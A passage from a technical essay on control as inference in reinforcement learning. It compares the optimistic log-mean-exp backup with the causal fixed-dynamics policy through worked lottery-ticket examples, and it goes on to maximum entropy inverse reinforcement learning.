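| 0.1 (the truth) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.51 | 1.99 |
| 0.943 (posterior dynamics) | 4.71 | 1.96 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.30 | 2.70 |

The penalty depends only on how far the odds move. Making the win certain incurs a penalty of log 10 = 2.30 whether the prize is 5 or 5 million, so a large enough prize always outweighs it. The agent can always keep the true odds with no penalty, as the first row shows, so log-mean-exp is never below the expected value.

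The causal policy removes the optimism by keeping the true transition probabilities fixed. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), fixing the dynamics at the model's own predictions gives a soft backup without the distortion. The distortion can return if a modeller uses a "mean-field" approximation, which lets the distribution over states vary separately from the distribution over dynamics. The best-fitting dynamics then again give too much probability to valuable next states.

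Optimism about an outcome is easier to justify when someone can influence it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity for teams of agents that learn to cooperate. A cautious agent may avoid a good joint plan because its teammates haven't learned their parts yet. Their method evaluates each action as if the team would behave somewhat better than it currently does, and subtracts a KL penalty. The optimism applies only to actions, and their definition of value still averages over the environment's transitions in the ordinary way.

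### Exponential utility and risk

The ticket's value of 2.76 is what economists call a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment that an agent finds as good as a gamble. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) defines it by averaging the utility of the outcomes and then converting the average back into a payment. If the utility of a payoff x is eˣ, the result is log E[eˣ]. With this utility function, each extra unit of payoff adds more utility than the last, so the agent seeks risk.

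The general form has a risk parameter κ:

(1/κ) log E[exp(κ × payoff)] ≈ mean + (κ/2) × variance

The approximation holds when κ is small. A positive κ rewards variance and a negative one penalises it. The ticket is worth 2.76 when κ = 1, approaches its expected value of 0.5 as κ approaches 0, and is worth 0.10 when κ = −1. When κ = −1, the maximum in the identity above becomes a minimum, and the agent behaves as if an opponent chose the odds and incurred the charge. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that this resembles planning for robustness.

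Howard and Matheson introduced this criterion for MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They showed how to maximise the certainty equivalent by value iteration over a finite number of steps, and by policy iteration over an unlimited number. They used the log-mean-exp backup as a deliberate model of an agent's attitude to risk, decades before anyone derived it from optimality variables.

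With an exponential utility, adding 3 to every payoff adds exactly 3 to the certainty equivalent. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) explains that the agent's choice therefore doesn't depend on how much it has already earned, so it only needs to know the current state. With most other utility functions, the agent would also have to keep track of its winnings. The same property lets the backward messages multiply from one step to the next.

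A κ of 1 can be a very odd description of people. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise with a sure payment of 50. The expected payoffs are equal, and most people take the sure payment. Under log-mean-exp, the lottery is worth 1,000 + log 0.05 = 997. If payoffs were measured in thousands, it would be worth 0.082, or 82 in the original units, which is still above 50. A modeller who chooses the units of reward is therefore also choosing an attitude to risk, perhaps without realising it.

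The path posterior's policy is not quite the risk-seeking optimum of Howard and Matheson. Their agent would always buy the ticket, because 2.76 is more than 1, while the path posterior's policy buys 85% of the time. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, worked out what that randomised policy optimises. They consider agents that maximise

(1/κ) log E[exp(κ × (total reward − Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)))]

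with κ between 0 and 1. The extra term rewards unpredictable actions. As κ approaches 0, the objective becomes expected reward plus causal entropy, and as κ approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches the path posterior's. (When κ is exactly 1, the action probabilities cancel and every policy that gives each action some probability scores the same, so the path posterior's policy stands out only as a limit.) Halfway between, at κ = 0.5, the ticket is worth 1.50 and the agent buys it 62% of the time, compared with 38% at one end and 85% at the other.

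Control engineers reached a similar conclusion by studying systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Watson and Peters (2021), in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, compare such an inference method with classical risk-sensitive control. The classical method allows a risk parameter of either sign, but the inference method can only be risk-seeking because the factor that turns costs into likelihoods must be positive. They regard this as an inherent issue for control as inference, but think it may help an algorithm search for solutions to nonlinear problems.

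In these systems, risk-seeking looks more like neglecting deviations than taking gambles. Suppose a deviation x from the target has cost x²/2, and the environment adds noise with variance 1 before the cost is evaluated. The expected cost is x²/2 + 1/2, so the noise doesn't change the benefit of correcting the deviation. With log-mean-exp, the cost is x²/4 plus a constant. The deviation counts half as much because the noise might cancel it, so the controller makes a weaker correction. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) also describes risk-seeking as a weakening of control.

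*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) gives some experimental evidence of the harm. The test used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs are uncertain and drift over time, with four options, 200 rounds and 1,000 simulated runs. An agent based on exponentiated rewards did substantially worse than a policy that never explored, whatever the mix of drift and noise, and the gap was largest when drift dominated. This is expected from the formula, because for a Gaussian payoff, log-mean-exp equals the mean plus half the variance. An option therefore looks better just because it is uncertain, and drift keeps renewing the uncertainty. The agent was far too optimistic in this test, though optimism can encourage useful exploration.

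### Several long shots in a row

Suppose the agent receives a prize of 10 only if three independent events happen one after another, each with probability 0.1, and receives nothing otherwise. The chance of winning is 0.001 and the expected payoff is 0.01. The log-mean-exp backup starts from the prize and works backward:

| Events still needed | True chance of the prize | Expected payoff | Log-mean-exp value | Posterior chance of the next event |
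|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 7.70 | 0.9996 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.40 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.14 | 0.961 |

Each extra 10% event divides the expected payoff by ten but lowers the log-mean-exp value by only about log 10 = 2.30. To keep the gamble equally attractive after each added event, an expected-value agent needs the prize to become ten times as large, while a log-mean-exp agent needs it to increase by only about 2.30. Over a long episode, the log-mean-exp agent can therefore prefer a plan that requires an extraordinary run of luck, as long as the final reward is large enough to offset these reductions.

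If the alternative is Safe, the policy takes this gamble 89% of the time. The posterior dynamics put the chance of winning the prize at 96%, but the true chance is one in a thousand, and the average return is 0.11. The posterior dynamics also assign different probabilities to the three events, although their true probabilities are equal. The distortion depends on how much value is at stake at each stage, so no single wrong belief about the odds could explain the agent's behaviour.

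### Why cooling doesn't help

A natural response is to lower the temperature, which usually reduces random mistakes. At temperature α, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is α log E[exp(V/α)], so κ is 1/α. The table shows how lowering the temperature affects the ticket.

| Temperature | Value of the ticket | Posterior chance of winning | Probability of buying | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
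| 10 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 4.77 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

Lowering the temperature makes the policy more decisive but also more optimistic. Below a temperature of about 3.3, the agent values the ticket more than Safe, and further cooling makes it more likely to make the wrong choice. As the temperature approaches zero, the value it assigns to the ticket approaches 5, the best possible payoff. In that limit, the agent plans for the best case and ignores the probability of each outcome, as long as it isn't zero. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent that valued the ticket at its true average of 0.5 would buy it only 0.7% of the time.

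Levine's remark that the solution approaches ordinary optimal control as the temperature falls is therefore true in deterministic environments. When outcomes are random, it is true for the causal policy but not for the log-mean-exp backup.

*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) treats a decision problem as a tree in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and the branch is random at others. It applies the same log-mean-exp formula at every point, with a separate inverse temperature for each. An infinite inverse temperature gives the maximum over the branches, zero gives the average, and minus infinity gives the minimum. Ordinary optimal control needs the maximum at the agent's points and the average at the random ones, but the trajectory-level model uses one temperature for both. If that temperature is high, the model's odds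 for the random outcomes are nearly right but the actions are nearly random. If it is low, the actions are decisive but the odds are badly wrong. For the ticket, the policy's return peaks at 0.756, at a temperature of about 6.2.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) interprets inverse temperature as the number of samples an agent draws when looking for the best option. Applied to chance, this would mean drawing the ticket several times and keeping the best result, though the match is only loose. The best of seven tickets pays 2.61 on average and the best of eight pays 2.85, so an agent that values one ticket at 2.76 acts as if it had seven or eight attempts. At a temperature of 0.1, it acts as if it had about 29.

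### When the gap closes

If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to a single next state s'. The expectation then has only one term, and

log E[exp V(s')] = log exp V(s') = V(s') = E[V(s')]

Both methods have the same values at the last step, and this equality carries back through every earlier step, so they give the same Q, soft value and policy throughout.

The KL penalty gives the same answer, because it is infinite for any change to deterministic transition probabilities. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, use this argument to show that randomness in the dynamics is what separates planning from several standard kinds of inference.

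Randomness at a given step makes the model optimistic only if the possible next states differ in V. By the identity, the log-mean-exp and expected values are equal exactly when the posterior dynamics match the true ones, which happens when every possible next state has the same V, as with the coin that pays 1 on either side.

The trajectory-level policy can be far too optimistic even in a nearly deterministic environment. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize of 20 and otherwise yields nothing, its expected payoff is 0.00002 but its log-mean-exp value is 6.19. This optimism is negligible only when the probability of the prize is small compared with exp(−prize), which is much stricter than requiring a small probability.

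Many test problems would not reveal this optimism. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small planning problems with different amounts of randomness. Standard inference methods chose good actions when there was little randomness, but when there was a lot, an approximate method designed for planning did better than all of them, even those computed exactly. However, the reward in these problems was all-or-nothing and came at the last step, so no method had to choose between a modest sure payoff and a rare jackpot. They also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, four of which had less than 5% of the maximum possible randomness. A method with an optimistic backup could do well on most of a benchmark like this and still fail badly on the ticket example.

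## Computing the causal policy and what it corrects

The path posterior gives buying the ticket a probability of 85% because it also raises the ticket's chance of winning to 94%. To get the causal policy, we find the distribution closest to the path posterior, varying only the action probabilities and keeping the true odds of every random draw.

### The transition terms cancel

As before, ρ is the product of a path's dynamics terms. A policy running in the real environment produces a path with probability ρ × (product of the action terms). The path posterior gives the same path probability ρ × exp(total reward)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The log of the ratio of the two is

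log ρ + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log ρ − total reward + log Z

and the log ρ terms cancel. Averaging over the paths that the policy produces gives the KL divergence:

D(policy's paths ‖ path posterior) = log Z − [expected total reward + H(A||S)]

Z does not depend on the policy, so the policy whose distribution over paths is closest to the path posterior is the one that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy.

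If the transition probabilities could vary too, they would no longer cancel. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, call the leftover term the "state divergence". It is the KL penalty for changing the transition probabilities, and it is zero when the agent's beliefs about the next state match the true dynamics.

For the ticket, Z is 18.46 and log Z is 2.92. The table compares five policies.

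| Probability of buying | Expected payoff | Causal entropy | Sum | Divergence from the path posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 0.378 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| 0.853 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.42 |

The fourth row is the path posterior's own policy, which reproduces the path posterior poorly. An agent that buys a real ticket 85% of the time ends up on the losing path in 77% of episodes, but that path's probability under the path posterior is only 5%. If the agent buys less often, its distribution over paths gets closer to the path posterior.

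No policy reduces the divergence to zero. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, show why with a one-step control problem in which Gaussian noise disturbs the state. If the noise has variance 1 and the cost of a deviation x is x²/2, the posterior for the next state has variance 1/2. The controller can shift the average outcome and add variance by randomising its actions, but it can't remove the noise, so the next state's variance can't fall below 1.

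### Working backward

We can find the best policy with one backward sweep, as with the backward messages. At the last step, the policy in each state has to maximise

Σ π(a) × [r(a) − log π(a)]

Let V = log Σ exp r(a). Levine rewrites the sum of expected reward and entropy as V minus the KL divergence of π from the distribution exp(r(a) − V). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π(a) = exp(r(a) − V), and it achieves a sum of V.

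One step earlier, the agent receives its immediate reward, then the environment draws the next state, and the rest of the episode is worth V(s'). The objective is an expectation under the true dynamics, so the draw contributes the plain average of V(s'). The full procedure is:

1. At the final step, set Q(s,a) = r(s,a).
2. Compute the soft value, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).
3. Move back one step and set Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')], using the true dynamics.
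4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start. The policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Only step 3 differs from the trajectory-level calculation, which has log E[exp V(s')] in place of E[V(s')].

The ticket's value is now 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, and Safe is still worth 1. The soft value of the choice is log(e¹ + e^0.5) = 1.47, so the agent buys with probability exp(0.5 − 1.47) = 0.378. It earns 0.622 × 1 + 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.81 on average, compared with 0.57 for the path posterior's policy. The model also predicts a return of 0.81, since it uses the same odds as the real ticket. (The soft value is higher than the return because it includes 0.66 of entropy. Anyone who tests for optimism by comparing values with returns needs to subtract the entropy first.)

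The difference is larger for the prize of 10 that depends on three 10% events in a row. The path posterior's policy took that gamble 89% of the time and earned 0.11. The causal policy values it at 0.01, takes it 27% of the time and earns 0.73. That is still often for such a bad bet, but the cause is the temperature, not a mistake about the odds. Lowering the temperature now raises earnings. In the original ticket problem, the causal policy earns 0.76 at a temperature of 10, 0.81 at 1 and 0.997 at 0.1.

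Discounting works differently under the two backups. Levine points out that a discount factor γ is equivalent to a 1 − γ chance at every step that the episode ends in a state worth zero. With an ordinary average, this gives the usual rule, Q = r + γE[V(s')]. With log-mean-exp, the backup is also optimistic about whether the episode ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and continuing is certain to be worth −5. The ordinary average gives a future value of −4.5, while log-mean-exp gives −2.24, because the posterior dynamics raise the chance of ending from 10% to 94%.

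### Why the looser fit gives the better policy

Levine admits that fixing the dynamics by hand is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" in a framework meant to derive behaviour from probability theory, so he also describes it as structured variational inference. Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. It is structured when the family keeps some of the dependence between variables, in this case the chain of states and actions. Levine's family contains every distribution with the true starting state and true transitions, whatever the policy.

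The method rests on an inequality:

log Z ≥ expected total reward + H(A||S)

The gap between the two sides is the divergence in the table above. For the ticket, the best policy raises the right side to 1.47, while the left side is 2.92. In variational inference, such a gap usually counts as approximation error, which a richer family of distributions would reduce. Here the only way to narrow the gap is to let the odds change, and closing it completely brings back the path posterior and its policy of buying 85% of the time.

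So the exact path posterior is worse than the approximation for choosing actions, because it describes what an observer would infer about the past, while the agent has to choose before the draw. The restricted family adds the information missing from the posterior about which uncertain quantities the agent controls.

Fixing the dynamics corrects the policy only if we also average the KL divergence over the paths that the policy would really produce. If we keep the true odds in those paths but minimise the divergence of the path posterior from them, the average runs over the posterior's paths, most of which are lucky wins. The best-fitting policy then buys with probability 0.853 again.

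The causal objective is also easier to learn from experience. Levine notes that the trajectory-level objective contains the logs of the transition probabilities, which are unknown without a model of the environment. The causal objective contains only rewards and the agent's action probabilities. Fu and colleagues give both kinds of derivation for every task they study and consider the variational one more appropriate when the dynamics are random.

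### Raising the price of better odds

Other researchers have reached the same policy, or something close to it, by different routes. One route is to make altered odds more expensive.

The separate inverse temperatures in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, make this possible. A branching point with inverse temperature β has the value

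V = (1/β) log Σ P(branch) × exp(β × [reward + V(next)])

P(branch) is the probability of a branch before any optimisation. At the agent's choices it can be uniform, and at random draws it comes from the dynamics. The agent incurs a penalty of 1/β for each unit of KL divergence from these probabilities. In the path posterior, this penalty is 1 per unit for changes to both actions and draws. As β approaches 0 at the draws, the penalty for changing their odds grows without limit, so the agent keeps the true odds and values each draw at its ordinary average. Keeping β = 1 at the choices then gives the causal policy.

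The table keeps β = 1 for the choice and varies it for the draw.

| β at the draw | Value of the ticket | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | 0.269 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.290 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.853 |
| ∞ | 5.00 | 0.982 |

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) names the main combinations of β values. A positive β for choices and a β near 0 for draws give "bounded-rational control" of a random environment, which is the causal policy. Two positive values give risk-seeking control. A large positive β for choices and a large negative β for draws approximate a robust decision, in which the agent prepares for the worst case.

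The rows from 0 to 1 cover the range of policies Ito and Kashima described. The other rows extend that range to more cautious policies at one end and more optimistic ones at the other.

A finite penalty discourages optimism without ruling it out. Nuijten and colleagues use one in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as parts of one inference problem. Their 2026 objective adds to a plan's expected cost a "complexity" term that penalizes departures from the agent's predictive model. In a maze with random transitions, their method did better when inferring policies than methods that inferred fixed plans, as we should expect, since a policy can respond to a random outcome after it happens.

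### Repeating the inference

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, get the causal policy from the first round of a loop. Each round uses the current policy as the prior over actions, weights the resulting paths by exponentiated reward, and finds the policy that comes closest with the dynamics held fixed. The backup gains one term:

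Q(s,a) = log π_old(a|s) + r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

If the loop starts from a uniform policy, log π_old is the same for every action, so the first round produces the causal policy. The second round starts from that policy, and the rewards shift it further in the same direction. For a single choice like the ticket, n rounds have the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/n.

Rawlik and colleagues also analyse a loop without the restriction, in which each round adopts the exact posterior's policy. When both loops start with equal probabilities of choosing Safe and Ticket, they end with policies that favour opposite options.

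| Rounds | Probability of buying, dynamics fixed | Probability of buying, exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.971 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.007 | almost 1 |

They prove that the fixed-dynamics loop converges to the lowest expected cost, or equivalently the highest expected reward. (In their 2010 preprint, convergence to an optimal policy was still a conjecture.) The divergence that each round minimises equals the divergence of the new policy's paths from the old policy's, minus the new policy's expected reward, plus a constant. Keeping the old policy makes the first term zero. A different policy makes it positive, so that policy can be the minimiser only if its expected reward is higher by at least the same amount. Any round that changes the policy therefore raises the expected reward.

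Their proof also shows that the loop's average shortfall in reward over N rounds is at most 1/N times the divergence of the best policy's paths from those of the starting policy. For the ticket, that divergence is log 2, so the average shortfall over ten rounds can't exceed 0.069. The actual average is 0.057.

The exact-posterior loop converges to always buying, which is the best policy for an agent with exponential utility. Rawlik and colleagues point out that the distortion vanishes as the rewards shrink towards zero. If we divide all the ticket problem's payoffs by 100, the exact posterior values the ticket at the equivalent of 0.511, very close to its true average. After a hundred rounds at this scale, the agent buys 38.0% of the time, almost the same as under the causal policy, and further rounds bring the probability down towards zero. Many small steps of exact inference can therefore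 replace one restricted step, although this saves little computation in a problem this small.

The fixed-dynamics loop yields the causal policy only if it stops after one round. Stopping there matters when modelling people, because later rounds remove the randomness that lets the model account for their mistakes.

### Changing the problem so that exact inference works

Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, object that fixing the dynamics is inconsistent with unrestricted Bayesian inference. They leave the inference alone and change the problem it is applied to. The altered problem has pessimistic odds, chosen so that the optimism of the posterior exactly cancels them out:

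altered P(s'|s,a) ∝ P(s'|s,a) × exp(−V(s'))

Here V is the soft value in the altered problem. Each action also receives a bonus equal to the KL divergence of the true dynamics from the altered ones.

The ticket's altered chance of winning is 0.00075, or about 1 in 1,337. Exact inference multiplies the weight of a win by e⁵, which brings the chance back to exactly 0.1. The log-mean-exp value under the altered odds is 0.105, and the bonus is 0.395. Their sum is 0.5, so the agent buys with probability 0.378.

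The ticket example is easy to solve because we know the final values in advance. In general, V and the altered dynamics depend on each other, so the algorithm solves the original problem, updates the odds and bonuses, and solves it again. It repeats this until the KL divergence between the posterior and true dynamics is at most one millionth for every state and action.

One test is a grid with a cliff and wind. In six cells, the wind pushes the agent left 35% of the time, down 35% of the time, and otherwise has no effect. The penalty is 1 for a step and 5 for a trap, and reaching a trap or the goal sends the agent back to the start. Without the alterations, the agent badly underestimates how often it will fall off the cliff. As the iterations proceed, this optimism disappears and the policy becomes the right one for the true dynamics. Arriojas and colleagues have no proof that the iterations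 always converge, and they tested only problems small enough to list every state or problems they first divided into a finite number of states.

They contrast their exact solution with structured variational methods, which in general provide bounds. That comparison is a little unfair to backward induction. The bound is on log Z, which the agent doesn't need, and in an MDP with known dynamics a single backward sweep finds the policy that maximises the bound exactly. Their method has to solve a new problem at every iteration, but it makes the tools of exact inference available for random environments, including a technique that solves very long episodes through the leading eigenvector of a matrix. It can also aim for dynamics other than the original ones. In one test the "up" action stopped working, as it might after a robot is damaged, and the method found a new policy that used the wind to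 reach the goal.

### What the correction leaves in place

The causal policy is risk-neutral. A bet that pays 51 or loses 49 with equal probability has an average payoff of 1, so the causal policy takes it as often as it takes Safe. A modeller who wants the agent to avoid large losses has to build that into the reward or use a negative β for the draws. Arriojas and colleagues cite work by Eysenbach and Levine showing that entropy-regularised policies are robust to changes in the environment, but this robustness doesn't make an agent averse to a bet with known odds.

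Irrelevant detail in the outcomes does not affect the causal policy, but irrelevant detail in the actions does, because the policy still favours having many actions to choose from. Suppose the shop sells the same ticket in ten colours, and each colour counts as a separate action. The total weight of buying becomes 10 × e^0.5 = 16.5 against 2.72 for Safe, so the agent buys 86% of the time. That is slightly more often than under the path posterior with one colour, even though the agent now has the odds right. Numbering the balls in the draw had a similar effect on enforced path entropy.

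The effect carries over from one state to another. For example, a corridor might have two doors, one leading to a room with a single action worth 1 and the other to a room with ten actions worth 0 each. The soft values of the rooms are 1 and log 10 = 2.30, so the agent picks the room with the worse actions 79% of the time.

A prior over actions can remove both effects. Arriojas and colleagues use the general form, in which the agent pays for departing from a prior policy π₀ instead of earning entropy:

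V(s) = log Σ π₀(a|s) exp Q(s,a)

A uniform prior within each room makes the second room worth 0 again. For the coloured tickets, a prior of 1/2 on Safe and 1/20 on each colour returns the probability of buying a ticket to 0.378. The modeller has to decide which actions are really the same, because the entropy calculation does not determine this.

The derivation assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics and computes its values exactly. An agent that learns from limited data can only estimate them. Suppose it tries ten different tickets ten times each, all with the usual 10% chance of winning. There is a 52% chance that at least one ticket will win three times or more, making it appear to be worth at least 1.5. An agent that trusts its average winnings will then prefer the luckiest ticket to Safe.

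The soft value adds an upward bias of its own. If two actions are both worth 0, the correct soft value is log 2 = 0.69. But if the agent's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability, the soft value averages 0.91, because the exponentials give more weight to overestimates than to underestimates. The same arithmetic made the ticket look valuable, but here it applies to errors in the agent's estimates instead of draws by the environment, so averaging correctly over the environment's draws doesn't prevent this bias. Rawat treats value overestimation as a problem of deep reinforcement learning in its own right, and pessimism as a separate principle for learning from a fixed dataset.

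### Is fixing the dynamics an ad hoc patch?

It does look like one if we start from the path posterior, because we then set up an inference problem, dislike the answer, and forbid part of the calculation. Levine's remark and the complaint from Arriojas and colleagues both start from that posterior.

With causal conditioning, Ziebart and colleagues took the environment's factor, P(S||A), as known and used maximum entropy to estimate only the agent's factor, P(A||S). Their derivation held the odds of the ticket fixed, so there was nothing to patch. Their paper also came out in 2010, eight years before Levine's tutorial. The principle determines which quantities to hold fixed, whereas in a patch there would be no reason for choosing those quantities.

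Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues offer a different defence. They show that several standard kinds of inference, such as computing a full posterior or finding the single most probable configuration, maximise the same expression except for the entropy terms they include. There is therefore no special reason to treat the full posterior as the only inference answer to a planning problem. In their scheme, planning includes the entropy of the transitions but not the entropy of the actions.

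This correction supports the causal policy less than it first appears to. Their objective has a risk parameter λ, and at λ = 1 it still allows the odds to be altered, subject to a KL penalty. The ticket's value is then 2.76, and the solution is always to buy it. The objective becomes risk-neutral only as λ approaches 0. The problem then becomes a standard linear programme for MDPs, with the true dynamics as constraints, and the solution is always to take Safe. Nuijten and colleagues describe the correction as essentially turning inference into maximising expected reward, which is accurate only in that limit.

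The altered ticket also weakens the objection. Arriojas and colleagues show that the causal policy *is* an exact posterior policy, for a ticket that wins once in 1,337 draws and comes with a bonus for buying it. If a policy can be an exact posterior policy for such a strange problem, being one is little evidence by itself that the policy is good.

So I think the objection defeats one derivation of the causal policy but not the policy itself. This reply relies on the environment being known, though. Suppose the agent thinks the ticket is equally likely to be one that wins 20% of the time or one that never wins. The overall chance of winning is still 10%, and a single purchase is still worth 0.5. If we fix the odds under each hypothesis but let the inference revise the agent's belief about which one is true, the ticket's value becomes log(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰) = 0.62, and the agent buys 41%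 of the time instead of 38%. The optimism returns because the inference shifts the agent's belief toward the hypothesis in which the ticket can win. To prevent this, the calculation must also hold the agent's beliefs fixed until it sees an actual draw.

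## Fitting a reward with the trajectory-level model

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the calculations so far, in which we knew the payoffs and worked out the behaviour. Osa and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

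Suppose we watch someone play the ticket problem 100 times. The player takes Safe 80 times and buys 20 tickets, two of which win. We know the odds and the payoffs in money, but not how much the player cares about money.

### Matching features

Behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward. If every outcome had a reward of zero, every policy would be optimal, including this player's. Gleave and Toyer point out that some ambiguities are harmless, because changing the scale of a reward never changes the optimal policy. Other rewards differ only in states that the demonstrator never visited, where they can make different actions optimal.

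In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a way to match a demonstrator's performance without identifying the reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles driven on a motorway or money won. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so a learner whose expected totals equal the demonstrator's has the same expected return, whatever the true weights are. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) state in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that if the expected feature totals differ by at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected returns also differ by at most ε.

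In the ticket example, the only feature is the payoff in money, with weight θ. The player's average payoff was (80 × 1 + 2 × 5)/100 = 0.9. A policy that buys the ticket with probability q has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5q, which equals 0.9 when q = 0.2.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, and adds the optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is small enough. If the list starts with a policy that always buys and averages 0.5, the first round sets θ = 1 and adds the policy that always takes Safe, which averages 1, more than the player earned. Under any nonzero weight, the player now scores below one of the two policies, so the algorithm stops with θ = 0. Gammelli and colleagues warn that imperfect demonstrations can produce this trivial answer.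 To match the player's average, the learner has to mix the two policies, taking Safe in 80% of episodes and buying in 20%.

Often many mixtures match the average. If the shop sells the ticket in ten colours, buying only red ones 20% of the time gives the same average as buying each colour 2% of the time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching gives no way to choose among such mixtures, and used Jaynes's principle to choose one.

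### A distribution over routes

For deterministic environments, Ziebart and colleagues look for the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature totals. As with the die, the answer is an exponential:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) is the path's feature totals, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best θ makes the demonstrations most likely. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature totals minus the model's expected totals, so these totals are equal at the best θ.

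The trajectory-level model gives equal probabilities to paths with equal rewards. Rival models that chose each action separately, according to its optimal value, did not have this property. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. A model that chooses turn by turn gives 50% to the route that starts differently and 25% to each of the other two, while the trajectory-level model gives each route a third.

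They tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each road segment by its type, speed and number of lanes, along with the turns between segments, and fitted one set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The next-best method, which chose turn by turn, reached 77.74%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.38%.

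The road network was a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states. The 2008 model and the causal one are identical in deterministic environments, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. In the taxi study, maximum-entropy models beat the best competing model by about one percentage point, but this result doesn't help in choosing between the two kinds of maximum-entropy model when outcomes are random.

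### Adding chance with two assumptions

To extend the model to random environments, Ziebart and colleagues imagine that all the draws happen before the episode begins. A list o records which next state every action would lead to. There are two possible lists for the ticket: one in which it would win, with probability 0.1, and one in which it would lose, with probability 0.9. Given the list, the problem is deterministic and the exponential formula applies. Averaging over the lists that are compatible with a path gives

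P(path) = Σ P(o) × exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ,o)

With θ = 1, the agent buys 98.2% of the time if the ticket would win and 26.9% of the time if it would lose, or 34.0% overall. These are the choices of an agent that can see the draw before choosing. The draw keeps its true odds, but 29% of the tickets the agent buys are winners.

The sum over lists is usually too large to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assume that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(θ,o) is the same for every list. With these assumptions, the formula becomes

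P(path) ≈ exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ) × (product of the dynamics terms)

which is the path posterior. Both assumptions fail badly for the ticket. The probability of buying depends heavily on the draw, and Z is 151.1 if the ticket would win but only 3.7 if it would lose. The formula before the approximation divides the winning path's weight by 151.1, which keeps its probability below 0.1. The approximation divides it by 18.46, so its probability rises to 0.804 and the probability of buying rises from 34.0% to 85.3%. The approximation has replaced an agent that can see the draw with one that can change its odds, and the real player can do neither.

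### The published algorithm

The 2008 paper includes an algorithm for computing the expected feature totals that the gradient needs. In the notation used here, its steps are:

1. Set Z(s) = 1 for every possible final state.
2. Work backward, computing Z(s,a) = exp(r(s)) × Σ P(s'|s,a) Z(s') for each action and Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a) for each state.
3. Set the policy to π(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s).
4. Set D₁(s) to the probability of starting in state s.
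5. Work forward, computing Dₜ₊₁(s') = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a), where the sum is over states and actions.
6. Add up Dₜ(s) over time to get the expected number of visits to each state, and multiply by the state's features.

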